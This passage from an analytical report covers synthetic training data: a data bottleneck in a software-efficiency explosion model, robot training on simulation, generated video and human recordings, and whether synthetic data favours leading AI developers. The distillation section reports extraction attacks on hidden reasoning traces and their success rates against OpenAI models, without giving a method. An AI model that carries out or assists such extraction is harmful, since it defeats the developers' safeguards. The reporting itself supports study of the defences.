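An explosion that accelerates more slowly is easier to stop. The table assumes that, without data problems, the first doubling of software efficiency would take four months and each later doubling would take 20% less time than the one before. That 20% is close to what an r of 1.5 implies when λ is 1. In every row but the first, data problems make the first doubling 50% longer.

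| How the handicap changes | First doubling | Fifth doubling | All five | Compared with no data problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data problem | 4.0 months | 1.6 months | 13.4 months | 1.0 times |
| Stays the same | 6.0 | 2.5 | 20.2 | 1.5 times |
| Grows 10% with each doubling | 6.0 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 1.8 times |
| Grows 25% with each doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 2.2 times |
| Grows 50% with each doubling | 6.0 | 12.4 | 44.6 | 3.3 times |

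If the handicap grows by 25% with each doubling, acceleration stops and the total delay exceeds Forethought's factor of two. The closer r is to 1, the less the handicap has to grow to stop acceleration. With an r of 1.1, growth of about 7% per doubling would be enough, while with an r of 2 it would take about 40%.

Generating data could take little time at first and still slow progress later. Suppose it initially takes up a tenth of the time, and this part of the work doubles each time software efficiency doubles. In the same example, the first five doublings of efficiency take 4.0, 3.5, 3.3, 3.5 and 4.1 months. Progress speeds up until the third doubling and then slows down, so early acceleration would not show that progress will keep accelerating.

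The difficulty may rise for several reasons. Harder problems can lower the share of attempts that succeed, and wrong answers may become harder to detect once people can no longer check the work. Each new method also takes AI further from the subjects people have written about. In research that needs slow experiments, such as long training runs, AI can't get the results sooner just by thinking faster.

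But the generator improves too, which can keep the success rate steady. More efficient models also use less compute per attempt, and AI that learns from fewer examples needs less generated data. A roughly constant handicap is plausible for tasks that a computer can check exactly, such as formal proofs, but the case for it is much weaker for research judgment, where only later results show whether a decision was good.

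Forethought also describes a case in which the handicap shrinks. Data may have become steadily harder to improve as it approached the human-quality ceiling, so past progress would already include that slowdown. If the difficulty then stopped rising above the ceiling, progress would accelerate more than past trends suggest. Forethought considers this less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling, because creating data from scratch is a different kind of work from collecting it. The argument gives the opposite result if the difficulty depends on how good the data already is rather than on its distance from the human level, because the difficulty would then keep rising above the ceiling.

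## Simulation and generated video as training data for robots

Developers of language models worry about using up the text on the web, but developers of robots started with almost no data, because people have rarely recorded the exact movements of their hands. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that robotics has no public stock of data equivalent to the estimated 300 trillion tokens of text. Robotics therefore needs more from synthetic data than language modeling does, because it has no large supply of human data to extend.

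### How little robot data exists

A robot learns from recordings that pair camera and sensor readings with the motor commands that followed. People usually make these recordings by teleoperation, steering the robot through a task with hand controls. Researchers call each recorded attempt a trajectory. The model that controls the robot, called a policy, learns from trajectories to predict the operator's next command. Each recording occupies a robot and an operator. Potter adds that the controls are clumsy and often give no sense of touch, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

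Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a widely cited estimate of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, and many robots and operators had needed most of a year to collect it. At that pace, matching the large model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

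The figure is easy to check. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 95,000 years to read Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens. But the comparison doesn't show how much data a robot needs, because a robot's control policy can take knowledge of objects and language from a model trained on the web. It may therefore need far fewer hours of movement data than a language model needs hours of text.

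Internet video doesn't fill the gap, although there is a lot of it. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole internet has 10 trillion seconds, or more than 300,000 years. But a video of someone folding laundry contains no motor commands, and Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover precise finger movements from flat images any time soon.

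By late 2026, some datasets held much more than one year of recordings, mainly because developers had started recording people instead of robots. The table draws on Goldberg; *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model for humanoid robots; Xiaomi (2026); Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026); 一水's *看了20万小时“人类干活实录”，机器人悟了* (2026); and Generalist's *GEN-1*.

| Dataset | Hours | Years | What it contains |
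|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1, in-house (2025) | 88 | 0.01 | A teleoperated humanoid |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in-house (2026) | 7,200 | 0.8 | Robots in real homes |
| Largest teleoperation dataset by mid-2025 | About 8,800 | 1 | Teleoperated robots |
| Open-HumanWAM (2026) | 50,000 | 6 | First-person video of people |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, pretraining (2026) | 100,000 | 11 | People using handheld grippers |
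| Ambi Robotics (2025) | About 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting packages |
| Riemann-1.0 (2026) | 232,000 | 26 | Mostly first-person video of people |
| GEN-1 (2026) | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |

The number of hours of robot data can be misleading on its own because it doesn't measure how varied the tasks were. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million varied packages, a task that hardly changed.

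### Training in a physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates how objects move and collide. A developer builds a virtual scene and varies the positions of objects, the lighting, the weights and the friction, so that the policy (the program that controls the robot) doesn't depend on one exact setting. The policy can learn by trial and error, with the simulator scoring each attempt, or it can imitate demonstrations that software has generated from a smaller set. The developer then runs the trained policy on a real robot.

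NVIDIA multiplied demonstrations for GR00T N1 with the program DexMimicGen. People first recorded a few dozen demonstrations by controlling a simulated humanoid with their hand movements. The program cuts each demonstration into segments that each involve a single object. When an object appears in a new place, the program shifts the segment so that the hand moves the same way relative to the object, then fills in the movement between segments. It replays the sequence in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds.

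In 11 hours, NVIDIA made 780,000 trajectories this way, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations. The trajectories added little variety for their number, because more than two thirds of them showed a humanoid moving an object from one container to another, with 10,000 versions for each of 54 pairs of containers.

Simulation works best for balance and whole-body movement. In October 2026, *SuperMimic* trained a humanoid to copy recorded human motions. After three hours of training on one GPU, its policy scored higher than SONIC, an earlier system trained for seven days on 128 less powerful GPUs. The policy also worked on a real Unitree G1 robot. For skills like these, compute is no longer much of an obstacle, and developers don't need large datasets from real robots.

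Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that it depends on changing contact between surfaces, tiny deformations and friction from microscopic roughness, all of which are difficult to measure. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. Cloth, liquids and tools are similarly hard to simulate. Simulated cameras and touch sensors also differ from real ones, so a policy may react to details that exist only in the simulation.

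*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) tested a robot hand that moves objects between its fingers. On the real hand, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded 32% of the time across five objects, compared with 54% for one trained only on real demonstrations. A policy trained on both succeeded 71% of the time.

### Training on generated video

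Video models have seen cloth, liquids and tools in millions of clips, so they can depict tasks that are hard to simulate. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe NVIDIA's method for turning that ability into robot data:

1. Fine-tune a video model on teleoperation footage of the target robot, so that it learns how the robot looks and moves.
2. Give the model a starting image and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and have it generate a video of the robot doing the task.
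3. Infer the motor commands with a second model, which looks at two frames and predicts the movements between them.
4. Train the policy on the videos and the inferred commands.

Physical errors can enter at the second step, because a video model learns what videos usually show and has no built-in laws of motion. A generated cup might rise before the fingers close on it. The third step would then assign commands to this impossible event, and a robot that followed them would lift its hand without the cup. The videos also don't record force, so the policy has to learn how hard to grip from other data.

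The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies this mismatch between images and feasible actions as the main failure of generated training data. Jang and colleagues measured part of the problem by scoring generated robot videos for physical plausibility. Four fine-tuned video models scored between 13% and 65% on behaviors absent from the fine-tuning data. The graders were AI models that sometimes misjudge physics, but video models with higher scores tended to produce better policies in simulation.

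Checking generated videos makes them much better training data. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) verifies generated trajectories by replaying them, which serves the same purpose as running a test suite on generated code. When every trajectory was checked, one type of policy succeeded in an average of 43% of attempts across seven tasks. The average fell to 33% when 80% of trajectories were checked, and to 21% when half were.

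#### Tasks that no one demonstrated

In DreamGen, Jang and colleagues used generated video to teach a humanoid robot new behaviors. They fine-tuned a video model on 2,884 recordings of the robot picking up and placing objects in one room, then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other tasks, including ironing a shirt and opening a laptop. A policy trained on these videos scored an average of 43.2% on the real robot, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the original recordings. In rooms the robot had never seen, the average scores were 28.5% and 0%.

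These scores include partial credit. In the pouring task, picking up the bottle earned half a point, so the robot completed fewer tasks than the averages suggest. Results ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. Still, the policy learned movements that no operator had demonstrated on the robot. The information came from the internet videos used to train the video model, so an outside generator converted human data into a form that a robot can use.

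More video brings diminishing returns. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generated trajectories, so each equal gain required multiplying the dataset by the same factor. Other methods reach a limit sooner. Grounded-Dreamer's gains nearly stopped at about 150 trajectories on the two tasks tested. *V-Dreamer* (2026), which uses a video model to help create simulated demonstrations, got its best result, 37% on unfamiliar mugs, with 2,500 trajectories.

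#### World models that respond to commands

Many systems from 2026 reverse DreamGen's third step by giving a model a motor command and having it predict what the cameras will show next. Such a world model can replace a physics simulator because a policy can try an action in it and receive a predicted result.

*WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a world model and on a real robot for six combinations of task and policy, with 120 attempts per combination in each setting. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.97, so the world model was good at predicting which policies would work. It was less consistently useful as a source of training data. Training on 480 successful attempts generated by the world model and 401 recorded ones raised the success rate from 71% to 91% when every attempt began from a fixed arrangement, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% when the arrangement varied. The recorded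 successes may account for some of both gains. The world model may also have overestimated success, since 94% of generated attempts succeeded, compared with 80% of recorded ones.

The value of generated training data depends heavily on which world model produces it. *BWM* (2026) reports a benchmark in which each world model supplied 25 trajectories for each of two simple tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle. The resulting policies succeeded between 14% and 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a policy trained on real data. BWM's own model scored highest and was the only one to beat real data. Two simple tasks can't show whether that advantage would hold for harder work.

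One way to correct a world model is to keep collecting real data. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot practices while its world model generates variations on the attempts. Recordings of the real attempts update the world model, which supplies better variations for the next round of training. Video generation is slow, so it runs separately and the robot doesn't have to wait for it. The method can get more training data from each real attempt, but it still needs a robot to make those attempts.

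Developers can also skip the synthetic dataset and build the policy from a video model. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters that predicts video and motor commands together. It generalized to unfamiliar actions more than twice as well as leading policies without video prediction, and adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. This approach moves much of the compute from training to use, because the model must predict video while the robot works. After extensive optimization, DreamZero could update the robot's actions seven times a second.

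### Mixing real and synthetic data

Synthetic data can supplement real demonstrations or replace some of them. The table shows tests on real robots where synthetic data was a supplement. The block-placing result comes from *V-CAGE* (2026), the next three from Jang and colleagues, and the last from the robot-hand study.

| Robot and task | Real demonstrations per task | Synthetic trajectories per task | Success with real data only | Success with both |
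|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms placing blocks | 10 | 250 simulated | 20% | 55% |
| Humanoid, four tasks | 10 to 25 | 300 generated | 37% | 46% |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 10 | 100 generated | 23% | 37% |
| Low-cost SO-100 arm, two tasks | 10 to 13 | 40 to 50 generated | 21% | 46% |
| Hand moving one object | About 200 | 10,000 simulated | 73% | 93% |

Synthetic data helped in every case, but most of these policies had very few real demonstrations to learn from. Real-robot tests are also small. The block-placing result comes from 20 attempts, so a measured success rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 32% to 77%.

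Simulated data can still help when more real data is available. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) combined 4,000 simulated demonstrations with a varying number of real ones, and the mixture still beat real data alone at 400 real demonstrations. The proportion of simulated examples in each training batch made a considerable difference. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) increased the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 and raised one policy's success rate from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. Another policy never succeeded at either task, whether trained on any of the mixtures or on real data alone, so the simulator does not explain its failure.

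More simulation doesn't always make real data more useful. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid on 100 real demonstrations per task plus 400 or 800 simulated ones. Average success over three tasks was 46.7% with 400 simulated demonstrations and 53.3% with 800, a difference of four attempts out of 60. On one task, both mixtures did worse than a policy trained only on simulation. Zero-HLM suggests that the remaining difference between real and simulated images interfered with training.

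Replacing real data with generated data is a harder test, and results are usually slightly worse. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) compared 200 real trajectories with a mixture of 100 real and 100 generated ones on tasks where the robot had touch sensors. The best policy trained on the mixture scored 0.694 on the real robot, compared with 0.731 for all-real training, and other policies did worse with generated data. This was a mild version of the test, because the generated trajectories kept the motor commands of real recordings and changed only the predicted images and touch readings.

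*RoboDream* (2026) similarly kept 50 real movements and replaced the camera images with generated ones. The success rate fell from 36.3% to 30.0%. Generated images therefore seem to preserve most of a recording's value when the movements are real. This supports a cheaper way to collect data, in which an operator moves the robot through empty space and a model adds the objects afterwards.

### What an hour of data costs

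The compute used to generate video for GR00T N1 is unusually well documented. NVIDIA used about 105,000 GPU-hours on L40 chips to turn 88 hours of teleoperation into 827 hours of video, or 127 GPU-hours per hour of video. Pretraining the robot model took about 50,000 GPU-hours on the faster H100. After adjusting for the chips' peak speeds, generating the video took roughly 40% as much compute as pretraining, compared with 1% or 2% for rewriting text with a small model.

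The next table assumes $1 per L40-hour and $25 per hour of human work. For teleoperation, it uses RoboDream's report that 50 attempts took about two hours because someone had to reset the scene each time. It also assumes each attempt lasted 30 seconds, the average length of NVIDIA's simulated trajectories.

| Source | What one hour of data takes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | About six seconds on NVIDIA's cluster, once someone has built the scene | Mostly the work of building scenes |
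| Generated video | 127 GPU-hours | $127 |
| Teleoperation | Almost five hours of work | $120, plus the robot |
| Wearable recorder | About one hour of work | $25, plus the device |

In 2025, generated video was probably no cheaper per hour than teleoperation. Its advantage was that NVIDIA could make 827 hours of it in a day or two without more robots or operators, and the video could show situations that would be awkward to set up in real life. Better chips and video models should reduce its cost, while the cost of teleoperation depends mainly on wages. But an hour of generated video may contain less that is new to the policy, so it won't necessarily be better value even if it becomes cheaper.

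### Recording people instead

The low cost of wearable recorders helps explain why several companies are investing in real data. Generalist, an American startup, has workers wear pincers that capture small movements and images during manual work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The workers don't need a robot, and they can work at normal speed and feel the objects. Generalist raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026, according to *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026).

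Generalist's main evidence is that more data predictably improves its policies. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes pretraining models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuning them on the same tasks. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the number of pretraining trajectories, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each group of tasks. Success on real robots also rose with more pretraining data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept getting better. Generalist found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume.

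GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on more than half a million hours of data that included no recordings of robots. After about an hour of robot data for each task, it succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. The jump from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining. The rise to 99% is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because Generalist also used more compute, reinforcement learning and better methods for running the model.

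By August 2026, Generalist needed even less data for a new task. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten simple tasks after the model saw one demonstration a few seconds long, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked as a prompt for the real robot, even though the pretraining data contained no simulation. If that result holds up more widely, some simulated data could show a robot what to do instead of teaching it how to move.

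Xiaomi found a similar pattern with 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. The success rate in unfamiliar homes kept rising with more pretraining data and larger models. With an average of less than 10 hours of demonstrations per new task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model. Generalist and Xiaomi both tested their own models and have products to promote, but they found the same trend with separate datasets.

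First-person video is even easier to collect, but developers must infer more from it. Le Fil Robotique reports that a model pretrained on Open-HumanWAM's 50,000 hours of human video, then trained on robot data, succeeded in 92% of attempts in tidy scenes on a simulated benchmark, but only 69% when the scenes were randomized.

Goldberg favors another source of real data, robots that already do paid work. Developers would combine learned policies with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then use the recordings to teach related skills. Waymo's robotaxis and Ambi's package sorters already work this way, though Goldberg has a stake in Ambi's success. The approach spreads slowly from one task to the next, but customers pay for the data collection.

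Real data and simulation may also suit different stages of training. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, describes robotics as "science rich and data poor" and expects it to develop as language models did, with pretraining on human recordings and then reinforcement learning. Because people can't keep correcting robots on every new task, Vedder wants developers to rebuild real scenes in conventional physics simulators and let policies practice there. This depends on solving the contact problems Goldberg describes, at least well enough for practice in the simulator to improve the real robot.

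### What the data supply implies for the pace of robotics

Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years looks less daunting as a cost. It is about 880 million hours, and paying people $25 an hour to collect that much data would cost $22 billion, before devices and processing. That is less than half of the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive says a gigawatt of AI computing capacity can cost. The work would occupy about 440,000 people full time for a year. Obtaining data for robots would therefore be expensive, as it may be for language models, but much of the money would pay for human work instead of compute.

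How long it would take to collect 100,000 years of data depends on whether collection keeps accelerating. GEN-0's dataset had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was growing by 10,000 hours a week. At that constant pace, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. But the company's total almost doubled in the five months before GEN-1. If it kept growing at that rate, about 4.4-fold a year, it would reach 100,000 years around 2031. Two data points from one company are weak support for this extrapolation, and new recordings would add less if workers mostly repeated familiar tasks.

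Robots can be useful before that much data exists. GEN-1 learned a few simple tasks well with less than a thousandth of it. General AI models may help too. Vedder reports that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person human recordings and teleoperation data, and that the model can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

Robots will probably improve faster at some skills than at others. Walking and balancing can improve about as fast as compute and simulators allow. Progress in simple handling depends on how quickly companies can record people doing varied work, which they can speed up by spending more. Delicate work with soft or slippery objects will likely take longest, because simulators and video models both represent contact poorly and many recordings don't include force measurements.

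Testing a robot's reliability also takes physical time. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails, on average, ten times in every thousand attempts. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. That takes 10 hours for folding boxes at GEN-1's speed of 12 seconds each, but 250 hours for a task that takes five minutes. Running more robots at once shortens the test, but someone has to build them first, and a major change to the policy means testing it again.

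## Whether synthetic data favors developers with the strongest models

In language modeling, synthetic data might mostly help whoever is already ahead, because the developer with the best model may also have the best generator. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese developers' use of American models, describes a feedback loop in which a stronger pretrained model solves more problems during reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from. The developer can then add the improved model's output to the pretraining data for the next model, which starts from a higher level, while rivals with weaker generators gain less each time.

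Rivals would fall steadily further behind only if a bigger lead brought a bigger advantage in data. If better data gives the leader the same head start in every generation of models, rivals stay a fixed distance behind. If they can get equally good data elsewhere, the head start disappears.

### Whether a stronger generator makes better data

A stronger model hardly helps when synthetic data is made by rephrasing existing documents. Niklaus and colleagues found no reliable benefit from using rewriting models with more than about a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues trained models that outperformed the models that had rewritten their training data. Competitors also don't have to generate this kind of data themselves, since anyone can download FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens.

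The best-known comparison for problems with checkable answers is *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024). Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the same amount of compute for solving math problems, which let the smaller model make three attempts for every one by the larger. The smaller model solved more of the problems at least once and found more varied solutions, although it also reached more correct answers by faulty reasoning. Models fine-tuned on its solutions did better than models fine-tuned on the larger model's.

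That result depends on how hard the problems are. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the smaller model solves a problem 40% of the time and the larger one 60%. If the smaller model makes three attempts, at least one succeeds 78% of the time, which is better than a single attempt by the larger model. On a harder problem, where the success rates are 2% and 20%, at least one of the smaller model's three attempts succeeds only 6% of the time.

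Even on harder reasoning problems, the model with the best scores doesn't always produce the best training data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that models trained on reasoning from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, performed better than those trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored higher on some of the target benchmarks.

Small differences in reliability matter more in long agent tasks because they add up over the many actions a model takes in sequence. The table shows a hypothetical case in which one wrong step ruins an attempt, the stronger model gets each step right 99% of the time and the weaker one 97%, and the weaker model uses a third as much compute per step.

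| Steps in the task | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Weaker model's successes for the same compute, relative to the stronger model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 2.0 times |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.4 times |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.05 times |

The weaker model produces more successes from the same compute on tasks of up to about 54 steps. On longer tasks, the stronger model produces more, and its advantage grows quickly. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the crossover could come at much longer tasks, but a stronger model is probably better at correcting mistakes too.

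Some developers seem to think that the strength of the model generating synthetic data matters. According to CNAS, the Chinese company MiniMax was allegedly collecting Claude's output when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. MiniMax would have had little reason to switch if the older model had been good enough.

### The leader's other advantages

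#### Compute for generation

Leading developers can pay for more failed attempts and longer reasoning, but generation of a given quality soon gets cheaper for everyone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are at most about a year behind the frontier. Most developers can therefore generate data with a model about as good as last year's best.

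Extra compute may help the leader more when it is used to test which data works. The same review cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. A company that can test many mixtures of data learns things that rivals can't learn by prompting its models. Everyone can get some of that knowledge from published studies, at least for rewriting.

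#### Unreleased models

A developer can also generate data with an unreleased model, perhaps one that is too expensive to sell. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares only publicly available models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, its best generator is two months further ahead than public scores suggest. Outsiders don't know how long companies usually use models internally before release, and rivals have private models too.

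#### Checkers and task environments

A strong model can also grade other models' work. CNAS points out that almost any model can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether another model has converted a whole program to a different programming language with every connected feature intact. The developer with the strongest model therefore has an advantage on tasks that no automatic test fully covers. Where a good test exists, the result doesn't depend on who runs it, and the advantage goes to the company that has paid for the most tasks and tests.

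The leading American companies spend heavily on expert data and task environments. China's industry for them is less developed, and CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on American models for them. The inference is weak, because Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have both described building thousands of simulated tools or environments themselves.

#### User interactions

The developer of a popular product can see what people use it for and where it fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could use reinforcement learning directly on user feedback to pull ahead of open models. Rivals can't get this information by prompting the leader's model. Companies that release their models' weights also get no feedback from customers who run the models on their own machines.

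This advantage depends on having many users, and the strongest model won't always have the most. Privacy promises limit it further. According to CNAS, for example, Amazon guarantees that its cloud service won't share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer.

### Training on the leader's outputs

Developers with weaker models can generate synthetic data with a leading rival's model instead. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models against the providers' terms. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls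 distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and dates the activity to late 2024 or earlier.

How much any one model has improved through distillation is disputed. OpenAI linked part of one distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Moonshot AI attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model mainly to its own architecture, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

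The reported volumes are large for post-training and small for pretraining. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. An even split would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. Even the high figure is less than half a percent of the roughly 30 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2.5.

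The data would have been cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model's price as $10 per million output tokens, half the $20 price of Claude Opus 5.5. Even at the higher price, 400 billion tokens would have cost $8 million, a tiny fraction of what leading companies spend on experts and task environments.

CNAS adds that distillation saves Chinese developers' scarce compute, because the model generating the data runs on American chips. The direct saving is small at the reported volumes. A generator with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10²² FLOP to write 400 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2.5. Distillation mainly saves these developers the far larger effort of building a model that can write such answers.

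Training on a leading developer's model outputs isn't enough to make a rival its equal. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the result depends partly on how many outputs the rival can get and how much compute it has for training.

#### Hidden reasoning

The benefit to the rival also depends on which outputs it gets. American developers usually show users a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full text. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how useful that text is for training. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. O'Shei's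 *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) adds that the difference remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has an interest in this result because it justifies hiding the reasoning. The experiment didn't compare a strong generator with a weak one, but it suggests that a rival who sees only a model's final answers gets less from that model than the leader does.

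Access to the strongest models' outputs is becoming harder to get. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans up to tens of thousands of accounts a week. According to O’Shei, attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those tests reflect real attacks, the leading developer's advantage should grow for skills that depend on long reasoning.

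佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro already shows that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation, because it improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defenses. This is a weak test because any developer that wanted distillation data had months to collect it. The campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* began in early July, and K3.1 Pro came out in late October. The next generation of Chinese models will be a better test.

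### What the gap between open and closed models shows

If the feedback loop were strong, developers of open-weight models should be falling behind, since the strongest models are closed. Raschka measured the gap by looking up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

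Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps, especially in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, before Moonshot AI had released K3.1 Pro's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on short cybersecurity tasks and on longer exercises in simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight with private questions.

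| What the test covers | Open model | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Long cybersecurity exercises | GLM-5.2 | 7 | AISI |
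| Public benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | Several | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap between open models and the leading models has no clear trend. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average at three months rather than four. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. AISI finds that the gap in cybersecurity is now smaller than the 6 to 10 months by which earlier open models trailed. If training on synthetic data from stronger models steadily compounded the leaders' advantage, the gap should have widened by now, unless something else offset the effect.

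#### Why a short gap has several explanations

The simplest explanation is that a better generator doesn't help much. Llama 3.1 supports this, because it was only ten weeks behind in July 2024, before the period the US agencies' accusations cover. But Meta was one of the richest developers, so its result doesn't show that a company with little compute could have done the same.

Alternatively, the loop may be powerful, but rivals may also benefit from it by training on the leader's outputs. If a rival needed one month to collect data from each new model and three months to train and release its own, it would stay about four months behind however quickly the leader improved. Faster progress would make those four months a larger difference in ability.

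Compute estimates fit this second explanation a little better. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, with overlapping margins of error, and K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, so matching GPT-5 by then should still have taken about a third as much compute. Distilled data could explain the rest of the reduction, but so could unusually good engineering at Moonshot AI or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

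Ergo's longer lag is also hard to interpret. Amazon runs one of the largest cloud businesses, so a lack of chips probably didn't cause the lag. Amazon may have been more careful than some rivals about training on other companies' outputs, or it may have started later or had a less experienced team.

Public benchmarks may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, using their own synthetic data or a leading model's answers, and open models are about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. The measured gap also depends on the subject tested. According to CNAS, Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distill, or perhaps because the companies concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

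Measuring the effect of distilled data directly would require training the same model twice, with and without that data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale.

### How the advantage differs by type of data

Having the strongest model gives a developer almost no advantage when the synthetic data consists of restated documents. That developer can train a larger model on the data, but this advantage comes from having more compute.

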